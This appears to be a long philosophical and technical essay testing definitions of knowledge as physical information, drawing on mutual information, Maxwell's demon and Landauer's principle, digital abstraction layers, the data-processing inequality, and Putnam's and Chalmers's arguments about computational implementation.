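Alternatively, the tester could enter different pairs of numbers in different runs, so that the calculator's display does have mutual information with the product. But so does a slip of paper with only the two numbers on it, because they determine the product, and multiplying them adds no information.

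The same problem arises outside mathematics. Suppose a computer films the whole container on Monday and on Tuesday works out from the film where the object is. Tuesday's computation adds nothing to the computer's mutual information with the container, though most people would say that Tuesday is when it finds out where the object is. Laws of nature are also a problem, because if every run obeys the same laws, a textbook on Newtonian mechanics has no mutual information with them.

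The necessity claim holds for a single fact that varies from run to run, because a region whose state is independent of that fact can only guess it. But Flint's definition is about the accumulation of knowledge, and a region can gain knowledge by calculating with information it already has.

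## The energy cost of acquiring and storing information

A rock in sunlight gains mutual information with its surroundings, but it doesn't seem to learn anything. A definition of knowledge might be able to exclude the rock based on how information enters a region. Recording a fact changes the state of some matter, and thermodynamics limits which changes are possible. If learning uses a characteristic amount of energy, a tester could look for that energy use in the shipping container without knowing which lumps of matter are computers.

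The second law of thermodynamics sets the relevant limit. In one form, no machine can repeat a cycle whose only result is to turn heat from surroundings at a single temperature into work. In another, the total entropy of an isolated system never falls. Thermodynamic entropy has the same formula as the entropy of the object in the container, but applied to the exact states of molecules, with natural logarithms, and multiplied by Boltzmann's constant, k.

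In 1867 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell described a being, now known as Maxwell's demon, that seemed to break the second law of thermodynamics just by knowing how individual molecules were moving. *Maxwell's Demon* (Kastner, 2026) quotes his letter, in which the being watches the molecules of a gas in two vessels and opens a hole between the vessels at the right moments, so that fast molecules collect in one and slow molecules in the other. One vessel gets hotter and the other colder, although the being has done no work.

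### Szilard's one-molecule engine

In 1929 Leo Szilard reduced the demon's task to a single yes-or-no question. *Information Thermodynamics* (Sagawa and Ueda, 2011) describes his engine. A box contains one molecule, which the surroundings keep at temperature T. The demon slides a barrier into the middle, trapping the molecule in one half, and then finds out which half it is in, gaining one bit of information. If the molecule is on the left, the demon lets it push the barrier slowly to the right-hand end, lifting a weight on the way. If it is on the right, the barrier moves left instead.

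The pressure of one molecule in a volume V is kT/V. Adding up the work as the volume doubles from V₀/2 to V₀ gives

W = ∫ (kT/V) dV = kT ln 2,

which is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature. The molecule gives up energy as it pushes, and the surroundings replace it as heat. At the end the molecule has the whole box to itself again, as it did at the start. Heat has become work, and apparently nothing else has changed.

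### Why erasing costs energy and measuring need not

Szilard thought that the measurement must produce enough entropy to save the second law. Rolf Landauer's 1961 work on computers pointed instead to the erasure of memory, as Bennett explains in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon* (2011). Erasing a bit sets it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before, so two possible states become one. But the laws of motion never merge two states of a closed system, so the difference between them has to survive somewhere else, usually in the motion of nearby molecules. Erasing a random bit lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. The entropy of the surroundings must rise by at least as much, which normally means that the memory gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat.

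At 300 kelvin, erasing a terabyte of random data requires at least about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ joules, enough to lift a milligram by about two millimetres. Real computers use far more energy than this minimum.

Charles Bennett showed that measurement can be done without expending this energy. Suppose the demon's memory starts in a ready state and moves to state L or state R depending on where the molecule is. Each position leads to a different memory state, so no states merge, and running the process backwards would undo it. Bennett has described a clockwork mechanism that could do this reversibly. Before the next cycle, however, the memory has to return to the ready state from either L or R. That step merges two states and requires kT ln 2 of energy, exactly what the engine gained.

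The philosophers John Earman and John Norton tried to design a demon that never erases anything. It runs one routine if the molecule is on the left and another if it is on the right, and the second routine ends by switching the demon's memory, known to be in state R, to state L. Each routine is reversible on its own. Bennett replies that both lead back to the same first instruction, where nothing in the demon shows which routine it has just run, so two histories have merged, which amounts to erasing information. Earman and Norton also argue that Landauer's principle cannot save the second law. If the demon obeys the law, the principle is unnecessary, and if it doesn't, the principle does not apply to it. Bennett concedes much of this and defends the principle mainly as an explanation of where the demon must expend energy.

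Even that depends on the memory. Sagawa and Ueda consider memories whose states differ in free energy, the energy available for work. If storing a result raises the memory's free energy by ΔF on average, the minimum costs are

measurement: ΔF − kTH + kTI
erasure: −ΔF + kTH

where H is the entropy of the stored results and I is the mutual information between the results and the thing measured, both in nats. (A nat is the unit that natural logarithms give, and one bit is about 0.69 nats.) A lopsided memory can make either minimum as small as you like, but the two always add up to kTI. Bennett's account is the special case where ΔF is zero.

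Kastner disagrees with Bennett more fundamentally, arguing that quantum uncertainty makes measurement require enough energy to keep the demon from violating the second law. If Bennett is right, a computer with a blank, symmetric memory can fill it with facts without giving off any minimum amount of heat, and has to give off a minimum amount only when it clears the memory. A tester who monitored the container for heat could then detect the computer erasing facts but miss it storing them.

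### How much work a bit can yield

The Szilard engine suggests another approach, which is to measure what information makes possible instead of what it costs. In *Second Law of Thermodynamics with Discrete Quantum Feedback Control* (2007), Sagawa and Ueda derived a limit on the work that anyone can extract from a system by measuring it and acting on the result:

W ≤ −ΔF + kTI.

The second law ordinarily limits the work extracted from a system at temperature T to −ΔF, where ΔF is the change in the system's own free energy. Having I nats of information about the system allows at most kTI more work. *Universal validity of the second law of information thermodynamics* (2023) points out that the original derivations of this bound rest on assumptions that real measurement and feedback may not satisfy, and derives work inequalities without them.

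The limit also covers unreliable information. Suppose the demon's detector reports the wrong side one time in ten. If the demon always moved the barrier all the way, a wrong report would require it to compress the molecule to zero volume, which would take unlimited work. The demon does best on average by stopping the barrier when the side the detector reported fills nine tenths of the box. It then gains kT ln 1.8, or 0.59 kT, of work when the detector is right and loses kT ln 5, or 1.61 kT, when it is wrong. The average gain is 0.37 kT. The detector supplies 0.53 bits of information, or 0.37 nats, so this gain is the maximum the limit allows.

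An experiment that Sagawa and Ueda describe did something similar with a plastic-like bead 300 nanometres across, in water. An electric field made the bead's surroundings act like a spiral staircase. The bead jiggled at random but tended to drift down. A camera checked its position every 40 milliseconds, and whenever it had moved far enough up, a computer switched the field so that it could not easily fall back. With a delay of 1.1 milliseconds between measuring and switching, the bead climbed. Each cycle, it gained 0.062 kT more free energy than the work put in, using 0.22 nats of information, an efficiency of 28 per cent. When the delay was longer than the roughly 10 milliseconds the bead took to settle, it drifted down again, because the computer's record of its position, though the same as before, was out of date by the time the field switched.

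So information can have a measurable physical effect, but kT per nat is a poor measure of how useful most knowledge is. If you know which of two sheds contains a can of petrol, that one bit gives you access to tens of millions of joules. That energy was already in the petrol and belongs to the free-energy term of the inequality, while the information term adds at most 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

### Accurate beliefs require evidence

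In February 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI safety, drew a more general conclusion from Maxwell's demon. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] The Second Law of Thermodynamics, and Engines of Cognition*, you have to observe something to form accurate beliefs about it, and any rational mind does work in the thermodynamic sense. He argues that if blind faith produced accurate beliefs, a demon with blind faith about where molecules are could turn warm water into ice and electricity.

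The one-molecule engine shows why this fails. Suppose a demon without a detector believes that the molecule is on the left, and moves the barrier as if it had the detector that is right nine times in ten. The demon is right only half the time, so it loses an average of 0.51 kT per cycle. No other way of moving the barrier would give it an average gain. To gain energy on average, the demon needs a memory whose state depends on where the molecule is, and that requires some physical connection between the memory and the molecule.

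The connection can be indirect. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse hasn't seen it, but has information about it from earlier observations of the Moon and the Sun. The argument rules out being right reliably, over many cases in which the fact varies, without any source of information, but it doesn't rule out a lucky guess. Flint names Yudkowsky's essay as an important inspiration for the posts on knowledge.

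Yudkowsky's further claim that gaining mutual information requires thermodynamic work is harder to reconcile with Bennett's reversible measurement. Yudkowsky regards the choice between assigning the work to measurement and assigning it to erasure as a matter of wording. That is reasonable for an engine that runs in cycles, because the total is the same, but less so for judging whether knowledge is accumulating, because a memory that is filling up may not have erased anything yet.

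### Why records are of the past

Thermodynamics may also explain why we have detailed records of last week but not of next week, even though the basic laws of physics work the same in both directions of time. Wolpert and Kipper (2024), in *Memory Systems, the Epistemic Arrow of Time, and the Second Law*, define a memory system as anything whose present state provides information about the outside world at some other time. They distinguish memories that work like a computer simulation from those that work like a photograph.

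A simulation calculates forwards or backwards from the present state, so it can provide information about both the future and the past, but it requires detailed information about the present. *Modeling the Arrows of Time with Causal Multibaker Maps* compares weather forecasts, which require precise global measurements and become unreliable after about a week, with weather records, which anyone can make with little effort and which can last for millennia.

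Footprints on a beach work like a photograph. You can infer that somebody walked there because you know that the sand was smooth before. You don't need to have seen it smooth, because the waves at high tide smooth the sand from almost any earlier state. This turns many possible patterns into one, as erasing a bit does, so the entropy of the surface pattern falls, while the total entropy of beach and waves rises. The second law allows this only in one direction of time. The smooth state therefore comes before the footprints, and the footprints provide information about the past.

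The starting state can be disordered, as long as some process reliably produces a known kind of starting state. In another of Wolpert and Kipper's examples, stones on the floor of a cave spell out "Help!". Stones that have fallen from the roof normally lie scattered at random, so you can infer that somebody moved them.

Every photograph-like memory that Wolpert and Kipper know of depends on the second law, though they do not prove that all such memories must. They think human memory probably works this way too. Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, reach a similar conclusion even for memories that dissipate no energy. They argue that a memory should not need fine-tuning to match the particular state of what it records. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time* (2021), by contrast, argues that the second law alone is not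 enough to explain the direction of memory.

This is a good account of what makes something a record. But it covers footprints and craters as well as diaries, so it doesn't help distinguish a beach with footprints from a person who knows who left them.

### Stored information that does not predict

A more promising result connects wasted energy with a particular kind of useless information. Still, Sivak and colleagues (2012), in *The thermodynamics of prediction*, consider a system at a fixed temperature that responds to a randomly changing signal, as a molecule in a cell responds to its surroundings. At each step the signal changes, which does work on the system, and then the system settles into a new state. The system's memory is the mutual information between its state and the present signal. Its predictive power is the mutual information between the same state and the next signal. Still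 and colleagues proved that

(average work dissipated as the signal changes) / kT = memory − predictive power,

with the information in nats. They call the difference "nostalgia".

A system that perfectly stores the present value of a signal with two equally likely values has a memory of 1 bit. If each new value is as random as a coin toss, the stored bit gives no information about the next value, and the system dissipates 0.69 kT every time the signal changes. If the signal keeps its value nine times out of ten, the stored bit gives 0.53 bits of information about the next value. The other 0.47 bits are useless for prediction, and the dissipation falls to about 0.33 kT.

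The equality applies only while the signal is changing. The system also loses energy as it settles, so nostalgia sets a minimum for the total loss. If the signal switches back and forth with perfect regularity, the stored bit predicts the next value perfectly and the nostalgia is zero, but the system still loses energy each time it adjusts to the new value. A good predictor can therefore still waste energy under the result in *The thermodynamics of prediction*. *Energy dissipation and information flow in coupled Markovian systems* (2018) calculated nostalgia and total loss for some simple models. Nostalgia came close to the total loss when the system settled quickly and the environment drove it strongly, and made up the smallest share when the driving was weak.

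Still and colleagues conclude that any system with a memory must be predictive to waste as little energy as possible. This is the nearest thermodynamics comes to separating useful information from useless information. But the result applies to every system that responds to a changing signal, including a stone that warms up during the day, because the stone's temperature at noon provides some information about the air a minute later. The formula also includes only information that helps predict the next signal, so a memory that will be needed in ten years may be classed today as "nostalgia", the paper's term for information with no predictive value.

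### Agents that affect what happens next

Still and colleagues assume that the system does not affect the signal. Animals and robots do affect what they will observe next, and Fiderer, Barth and colleagues (2025), in *Information Thermodynamics of Agents*, show that this changes the result. They define the work capacity of an environment as the highest average rate at which any agent could expect to extract work from it. In each round the agent receives a symbol, performs a physical operation on it and sends back another symbol as its action. In units of kT ln 2, the most work it can extract per round is, on average,

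H(action | memory) − H(observation | memory),

where H(X | memory) is the entropy that X still has once you know the state of the agent's memory. The agent gains by receiving symbols it can predict and sending out symbols that are random relative to its memory. This is similar to letting a gas expand from a known half of a box into the whole of it.

If an agent's actions have no effect on later observations, it can extract more energy by predicting those observations. In one example, a 1 is always followed by a 0, and a 0 is followed by either symbol with equal probability. An agent with no memory can extract at most 0.08 units of energy per round, while one that remembers the last symbol can extract 0.33.

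The result changes when the agent's actions affect what it receives. Suppose that sending a 0 always brings back a 0, while sending a 1 brings back a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. To predict as well as possible, the agent has to remember which symbol it sent. Its action is then not random relative to its memory, so the first term is zero and it cannot extract any work. An agent that chooses 0 about 71 per cent of the time and forgets its choice extracts 0.27 units per round, the most that any agent can. In this environment, no agent can both predict as well as possible and extract the most work.

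Fiderer and colleagues proved this for idealised machines operating at the limits set by the second law, and present-day computers are far from those limits. The result still rules out energy efficiency as a general measure of knowledge, because the agent that forgets its own action is more efficient as a result of knowing less about what is coming.

### Energy as a test for knowledge

If knowledge accumulates in a region whenever the region gains mutual information with its environment through a process that dissipates energy, then both the footprint and the sunlit rock qualify. Energy was dissipated when waves smoothed the beach and when a foot displaced the sand. The rock turns most of the light it absorbs into heat and keeps a trace of very little of it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, note that correlations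 generally build up whenever physical systems come into contact, and they tie meaning to what a system needs in order to persist.

Requiring the process to be efficient would exclude the rock, but it would also rank ribosomes, the parts of a cell that build proteins, above supercomputers. Few people would conclude that a ribosome knows more than a supercomputer, yet Fiderer and colleagues cite evidence that ribosomes carry out simple decoding steps using less than about ten times Landauer's minimum energy, far more efficiently than the best supercomputers.

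An energy measure of knowledge, like mutual information, does not depend on what the bits are about. A robot vacuum cleaner might store a thousand bits about its owner's habits or the results of a thousand coin tosses. If both strings are equally random, erasing either takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules at room temperature. Consistent errors make no difference either, because a demon whose detector always reports the wrong side can still extract the full kT ln 2 by moving the barrier the opposite way.

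Gaining knowledge also does not require dissipating a minimum amount of energy. Bennett explains that any deterministic computation can run as a series of reversible steps if it keeps a copy of its input, and that the energy lost per step can then approach zero as the machine runs more slowly. The computer that films the container on Monday and works out on Tuesday where the object is could therefore do Tuesday's work while dissipating almost no energy. Mutual information did not reflect the knowledge gained on Tuesday, and dissipated energy may not reflect it either.

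Thermodynamics sets one firm limit for the tester. A learner with a finite memory eventually has to erase some of it to make room for new information. Erasing uses free energy, which will run out in a sealed container. This limits how many bits the learner can take in and discard, whether they describe a coastline or record coin tosses.

Even this calculation requires a choice about what counts as a bit. Landauer separated the parts of a computer that encode its data from all its other molecular motion, and noted that engineers make the encoded states robust so that small fluctuations don't change what the computer does next. For an unlabelled region, the tester would have to work out that separation from the region's behaviour.

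## Information held in digital states

The electrons in a computer are practically never in the same arrangement twice, yet the computer can run a program the same way every time. This is possible because many arrangements are interchangeable for the purpose of running the program, and the machine's behaviour determines which ones. Flint's third candidate definition separates a computer from a rock by counting only the information that a region holds in such groups of interchangeable arrangements.

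### Groups that predict the next group

In *Knowledge is not just digital abstraction layers*, Flint calls a grouping of this kind a digital abstraction layer. It sorts the low-level states of a system, meaning its full physical detail, into groups called high-level states, so that the present group suffices to predict the next group. (Dretske uses "digital" in a different sense.)

Suppose a system cycles through four low-level states in the order 1, 2, 3, 4. If you group the odd states together and the even states together, the groups alternate, so you can predict the next group from the current group alone. If you group 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, you can't, because state 1 leads to the same group and state 2 leads to the other.

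Let f(x) be the group that contains the low-level state x, and T(x) the state that follows x. If nothing in the system is random, the grouping is a digital abstraction layer when, for all states x and y,

if f(x) = f(y), then f(T(x)) = f(T(y)).

If the system is partly random, every state in a group must have the same probability of leading to any given group. Mathematicians call this strong lumpability. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues use it in *Software in the natural world* (2024) to develop a theory of when a physical system has a level that works like software. In their example, a computer executes the command c = a + b, and the value of c depends on a and b but not on the spins of the electrons in the transistors. They prove that, if the low-level description leaves nothing out, groups that suffice for prediction also suffice for control. As *Emergence* (2025) explains, changing a computer's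 software reliably changes the state of its hardware, whatever the individual electrons are doing.

Flint's first example is computer memory. The electrons in a memory cell can be arranged in a vast number of ways, which fall into two groups, "high" and "low". If you know which cells are high, you know which instruction the computer will carry out next and which cells will be high afterwards.

The second example is DNA. The carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and hydrogen atoms at one position on a strand can be in many slightly different arrangements, but Flint distinguishes only four groups: adenine, cytosine, guanine and thymine. Telling four groups apart takes two yes-or-no questions, so each position can hold 2 bits. Flint doesn't say what the groups predict here, but a base normally stays the same, and when a cell copies the strand, each base determines which base goes opposite it.

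The third is a pattern in Conway's Game of Life that simulates the Game of Life. Each cell of the simulated board is a block of many thousands of real cells, and machinery between the blocks carries signals from each to its neighbours. If you group the states of the real board by which blocks are on, the current group predicts the next one, because the blocks follow the same rule as the cells.

Most groupings fail because a board's current group does not determine its next one. Flint's example sorts boards by whether each row has an even or an odd number of cells switched on. In the Game of Life, a cell that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a cell that is off switches on if exactly three are. Suppose one board has three cells on, side by side, and another has a single cell on in the same row. Both boards have an odd number of cells on in that row and an even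 number in every other row, so they belong to the same group. One step later, the three cells have become a vertical line, which makes three rows odd, while the single cell has switched off, which makes every row even. The two boards are now in different groups.

Even the successful groupings work only for states the system is normally in. A memory cell with a charge halfway between high and low might be read either way, and a chemically damaged base may belong to none of the four groups. If you deleted part of the machinery between two blocks in the Game of Life, the blocks would look the same but the next pattern might be wrong. The tester therefore has to leave out states the system rarely or never enters.

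### How the definition excludes the rock

Flint suggests defining knowledge as the mutual information between the high-level states of a digital abstraction layer in the region and the low-level states of the whole system. Knowledge accumulates when this mutual information increases. The definition is meant to cover what a genome holds about the environments of an organism's ancestors, what a computer records, and what the brain stores in its synapses.

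Defining knowledge as information held in digital states still works for the computer that looks for an object in one of 16 places, since its memory gains 4 bits about the location. The imprints that light leaves on the computer's case don't affect which memory cells are high and which are low, so the definition doesn't count them. Flint expects it to exclude the imprints on an orbiting rock as well.

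The rock is harder to exclude than the case. If a mark on a rock lasts, its present state predicts its next state, because the two are the same. A scratch is therefore a digital abstraction layer, though a very simple one. Tree rings are a better example, since a tree with seven rings will normally have eight a year later, whatever its atoms are doing. The number of rings also has mutual information with the number of years since the tree sprouted, so by this definition the tree knows its age. The definition excludes imprints that fade or change unpredictably, but not durable ones. Some philosophers also argue that you can find a suitable grouping in any object if you are willing to contrive one.

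### A memory full of random bits

A reader pointed out a more basic flaw. If you know the low-level state of the whole system, you also know which group the region is in, because the grouping is a fixed rule for sorting low-level states. Let X be the low-level state of the whole system and Z the high-level state of the region. The pair has no more states than X alone, so H(X,Z) = H(X), and

I(X;Z) = H(X) + H(Z) − H(X,Z) = H(Z).

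The mutual information is the entropy of the high-level state, regardless of how the region's contents relate to anything else. Flint had thought that digital abstraction layers solved the problem of the computer that draws a diagram of its own processor, but agreed with this point and admitted to having overlooked it.

The flaw can produce large errors, as in a case that did not come up in that exchange. Suppose a computer has a thousand memory cells, blank at the start of every run, and a circuit that turns electrical noise into random bits. As the computer fills the cells with these bits, the entropy of its high-level state rises from 0 to 1,000 bits. By Flint's definition, it has gained 1,000 bits of knowledge, 250 times as much as a computer that finds the object. If the cells instead start out full of random bits and the computer overwrites them with the object's location followed by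 zeros, the entropy falls from 1,000 bits to 4, so finding the object counts as losing 996 bits of knowledge.

A stricter definition of the layer would not solve this. Rosas and colleagues note that a stream of pure noise can meet their condition for a self-contained level, since no further detail would help predict it. They class such a level as computationally trivial, equivalent to putting every state in one group. Excluding trivial levels would rule out the noise circuit by itself, but not random bits in a working computer's memory, because the computer can move and add them like any other data.

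The obvious fix is to compare the region's high-level states only with the low-level states of its environment, as Flint does in the account of the search for the object. If the noise circuit is inside the region, the random bits do not count, while the object's location still counts for 4 bits. If the noise comes from outside, as radio static does, the random bits count in full, though they at least record something in the environment. Under this definition, however, a region cannot know anything about itself. To credit the computer with knowledge of its processor, the tester has to draw the region around the memory alone, so that the processor is part of the environment.

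### The data recorder

Even with this repair, the definition oddly implies that a data recorder that only stores images has at least as much knowledge as a computer that uses the same images to build a model of its surroundings. The recorder's memory is as good a digital abstraction layer as any other computer's, and it has at least as much mutual information with the surroundings.

This follows from a theorem called the data-processing inequality, which Chodrow (2017), in *Divergence, Entropy, Information*, proves in a few lines. Let X be the scene, Y the recording and Z anything that a computer calculates from the recording. Then

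I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

To see why, write I(X;Y|Z) for the information that Y still gives you about X once you know Z. The total information that Y and Z give you about X is the same whichever you read first, so

I(X;Z) + I(X;Y|Z) = I(X;Y) + I(X;Z|Y).

The last term is zero, because anyone who has the recording can calculate Z from it and learns nothing new from being given Z. The term I(X;Y|Z) cannot be negative, so I(X;Z) is at most I(X;Y). The inequality holds even if the processing includes random steps, as Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) note in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*.

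A hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner records whether its owner goes out each morning for 100 days. The owner has one of two equally likely habits, going out nine mornings in ten or one morning in ten, and for a given habit each morning is independent of the others. The record contains 1 bit about the habit and about 0.47 bits more for each morning, or about 48 bits in all. The machine then works out which habit the owner has, stores the answer in a single memory cell and erases the record. It now holds 1 bit instead of 48, so the definition implies that it has lost almost all its knowledge of the owner, even though it has worked out how the owner behaves.

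If the machine had kept the record too, the total would have stayed at 48 bits, because the habit can be calculated from the record. Processing never raises the total, and lowers it whenever information about the source is discarded. A commenter on Flint's post said that making a valuable abstraction requires throwing some information away, and Flint agreed.

Even if the region were drawn around only the cell that stores the habit, copying would still count as a much greater gain in knowledge than understanding. That cell's mutual information with the owner's behaviour rises from 0 bits to 1 when the machine does the calculation. Copying the whole record into a region large enough to hold it would have raised that region's mutual information with the behaviour to 48 bits.

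The inequality also applies to the layer itself. If the present high-level state is enough to predict the next one, each state is a calculation from the one before, and the layer can never gain information about a fact that doesn't change, such as the location of a stationary object. A computer with a camera can gain it only because its next state depends on the camera's signal as well as on its memory. The definition therefore has to let the tester use the input when predicting the next group. *Non-trivial informational closure of a Bayesian hyperparameter* (Biehl and Kanai, 2020) studies a related condition that does not need this allowance. A system meets it if knowing the environment would not improve your prediction of the system's next state, because its present state already contains the relevant information. The idea comes from Bertschinger and colleagues, who suggested that it might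 capture modelling in general, without assumptions about a system's internal structure.

Algorithmic information theory gives much the same result for the recorder. A reader of Flint's opening post suggested measuring a region's knowledge of a fact by how much access to the region shortens the shortest program that outputs the fact. This measure applies to a single object, such as an inscribed rock from space, without requiring many runs. But *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* proves that processing a string can increase this kind of information by no more than roughly the length of the program that does the processing. The reader soon had doubts too, having confused the length of a program with the time and memory it takes to run.

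The inequality has equally strange implications for AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess at a superhuman level by playing against itself. Finzi and colleagues point out that AlphaZero used no human games, only the rules and a learning algorithm that is simple to describe. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, ended up containing megabytes of information, yet both standard kinds of information theory imply that it learned little or nothing. The researchers attribute this result to the assumption that whoever reads the data has unlimited computing power, and they propose a measure of information that computation can increase.

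### Whether the verdict is about knowledge or danger

Flint accepts that a data recorder accumulates some knowledge, but objects to the claim that replacing sensor data with a model derived from it is always a net loss of knowledge. Flint's example is again the robot vacuum cleaner, which would be more worrying if it had a model of human psychology than if it had only recordings.

That reaction is at least partly about danger rather than knowledge. Two machines with identical models of human psychology know the same things about people, but one connected to the internet is more worrying than one locked in a cupboard. An owner's concern is therefore a poor measure of how much a machine knows.

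The objection also applies when there is no danger. If a security camera films a burglary and a guard recognises the burglar on the tape the next morning, the guard has learned who did it, but few people would say that the camera already knew.

It is less obvious that the guard knows more than the tape contains. The tape may also show the colour of the burglar's shoes and the time at which a neighbour's light went off, neither of which the guard noticed. If the guard writes down the burglar's name and wipes the tape, those details are gone, and it isn't absurd to call that a net loss. The counterexample in Flint's opening post does require a ranking, because it is that, under the definition, a recorder has more knowledge than a person who cannot recall their observations but can build models and act on them. Someone who cares mainly about details could accept that result. The objection to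 mutual information requires only that the guard gained something by recognising the burglar, which he did, since the data-processing inequality rules out any gain from processing a recording.

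## Arguments that any object implements any computation

The guard who recognises a burglar on a tape gains something the tape lacks, although the tape holds at least as much information about the burglary. The difference may be that the guard's brain carries out a computation on the images, while the tape only stores them. A definition of knowledge could therefore refer to the computations that a region physically carries out, or "implements". But this won't help if the philosopher Hilary Putnam was right to argue, in 1988, that a rock implements the same computations as a brain.

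### Putnam's rock and Searle's wall

Putnam's argument is about finite-state automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and a rule for which state comes next. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, spells out the definition of implementation that Putnam seems to assume. You sort a system's physical states into groups and match each group with a state of the automaton. The system implements the automaton if being in one group causes it to move to the group matched with the automaton's next state.

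An automaton that alternates between two states, A and B, goes A, B, A, B when it starts from A. Putnam argues that an ordinary object, such as a rock, is never in exactly the same low-level state twice, because it keeps absorbing changing signals from its surroundings. You can therefore number a rock's states minute by minute for four minutes and define A as "state 1 or state 3" and B as "state 2 or state 4", so that the rock also goes A, B, A, B.

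| Time | State of the rock | Group | State of the automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | 1 | 1 or 3 | A |
| 12:01 | 2 | 2 or 4 | B |
| 12:02 | 3 | 1 or 3 | A |
| 12:03 | 4 | 2 or 4 | B |

The rock has gone through the states A, B, A, B. The same method works for any automaton that takes no inputs. You list the states the automaton goes through, watch the rock for the same number of steps, and pair the two sequences step by step. You then group together all the rock states paired with the same automaton state. A program with a million steps only needs a longer list. The method works because we are free to choose the grouping, much as three grains of sand could count as a map in Newman's objection because we were free to define "precedes". Over these four minutes, the grouping even counts as a digital abstraction layer, because the current group is enough to predict the next.

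In the early 1990s John Searle similarly argued that the wall behind him could be seen as running WordStar, a word-processing program. Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* traces the idea to the 1970s, when Ian Hinckfuss suggested that a bucket of water in the sun might have the same functional organisation as a person.

Putnam argued against the theory that having a mind is just running the right program. His argument would be an equally serious problem for a definition of knowledge based on computation. If a robot vacuum cleaner knows about its owner because it runs a program that models people, then a paving stone outside the house also knows about the owner, because by Putnam's argument it runs the same program.

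Chalmers doesn't rely on the objection that "state 1 or state 3" isn't a real state, because there seems to be no objective distinction between natural and unnatural states that would exclude it. The groupings in real computers also combine vast numbers of different arrangements of electrons.

Schiller's *The Swapping Constraint* tries to distinguish an ordinary vending machine from Peter Godfrey-Smith's example of a bucket of water that works as one. Each coin dropped into the bucket puts the water in a new state and makes its own pattern of ripples, which a device at the surface converts into the right output, such as a Coke or a Coke with change. Schiller proposes that two physical states count as the same computational state only if you could swap them without disturbing the organisation of the system. An ordinary vending machine may be in a slightly different physical state each time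 it has received five cents, but swapping two of these states makes no difference to what it does next. Swapping two states of the bucket would change all the later ripples, so somebody would have to rebuild the converter.

### Chalmers's conditions on implementation

Chalmers thinks the main problem with Putnam's argument is that the table only records what the rock happened to do. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock might have cooled into a state that belongs to neither group. A system that implements the automaton has to move from A to B however it came to be in A. It also has to follow the parts of the rule that this run doesn't use. Suppose the automaton has two more states, C and D, which follow each other but never occur in this run. The table doesn't specify which states of the rock would count as C, or what the rock would do next if it were in one of them.

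These requirements are easy to meet. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a series of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, a part that stays where you set it. With the dial at 1, you count odd ticks as A and even ticks as B. With the dial at 2, you count odd ticks as C and even ticks as D. All four transitions are then reliable, including those that never occur. Many ordinary objects probably qualify, since radioactive decay might serve as the clock and a mark on a rock as the dial. Chalmers accepts this result and attributes it to the kind of automaton involved, which has no inputs and so can only follow a fixed sequence of states.

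An automaton with inputs is harder to implement, because the system must also be disposed to react correctly to inputs it never receives. A rock with a clock and a dial fails, since it does the same thing whatever the input. But Chalmers finds that a system with a dial and a separate record of every input it has received implements every automaton that gives the same outputs as it does for the same inputs. For example, one machine outputs zero for every number, and another works out whether the number is prime and then outputs zero either way. With a dial and a record of its inputs added, the first machine also implements the prime-testing automaton.

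This is a serious problem for a definition of knowledge, because a data recorder has a record of its inputs. Suppose a vacuum cleaner only logs, each morning, whether its owner goes out. You can group the logs by the number of outings they contain. A log with 40 outings moves to the 41 group if the owner goes out the next day, and otherwise stays in the 40 group. The recorder therefore implements an automaton that counts outings, although no part of it counts anything. If implementing a computation were enough for knowing its result, the recorder would know how often its owner goes out, along with the result of every other silent calculation that anyone could perform on the log.

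Chalmers's solution requires the states to have parts. A combinatorial state automaton has several components, each with a rule for its next state given the states of the others. To implement one, a system needs a distinct physical region for each component, and the rules have to hold for every combination of the components' states. For example, an automaton might count outings in binary, so that the second digit changes only when an outing turns the first digit from 1 to 0. A machine that implements this automaton has a separate region for each digit, and altering only the first digit's region would change what the second digit does at the next outing. The log has no such regions, because each digit of the count depends on all the entries.

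Chalmers concedes that some trivial implementations remain. You could build a system in which every component records the previous states of all the components and the input. Each component would then have a different state for every possible history, so you could contrive a grouping of its states that fits the computation. But with three components, each record triples in length at every step and reaches about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times its original length after 100 steps, so no realistic system could do this. Chalmers would still like to exclude such systems in principle, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each transition, but leaves open how to state that requirement.

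The condition about distinct regions may also be too strict, because a computer with virtual memory moves the same item between physical locations as space becomes free. But Chalmers shows that without any condition of this sort, a combinatorial automaton is no harder to implement than an ordinary one, so the recorder would again count as implementing one.

### Bishop on possibilities that never happen

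*Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) objects to the requirement about what a system would have done given other inputs. Its example is a robot that looks at a red square throughout its run and repeatedly reports the colour. The robot's program has many branches for other inputs, none of which it uses. An engineer deletes these branches one at a time, and no deletion changes what the robot does or the states it goes through. The program that remains is a fixed series of steps, which a simple counter, or a rock under Putnam's grouping, could match.

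Bishop's argument is about conscious experience. If the original robot experiences red, it is hard to believe that the experience fades because someone deletes code that was never going to run. The stripped-down robot must then have the experience too, and so must the rock. Bishop concludes that running a program can't produce experience. Chalmers objected that the stripped-down robot is no longer sensitive to its input. In reply, Bishop imagines that the original robot's camera link breaks and keeps sending the image of a red square. That robot is also insensitive to what is in front of it, but it runs the same program on the same data, so its experience should be the same.

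The argument is much less convincing when applied to knowledge, because a jammed dial carries no information even when it happens to be right. Suppose the robot can tell apart eight equally likely colours, so that its report has 3 bits of mutual information with the colour. If the engineer deletes the branch for blue, so that the robot would report red if shown blue, the mutual information falls to 2.75 bits. When only the branch for red is left, it is zero, because the robot would report red for every colour. The robot gradually loses its ability to know the colour, even though it sees only red throughout. Unused branches can therefore matter to knowledge, whether or not they matter to experience.

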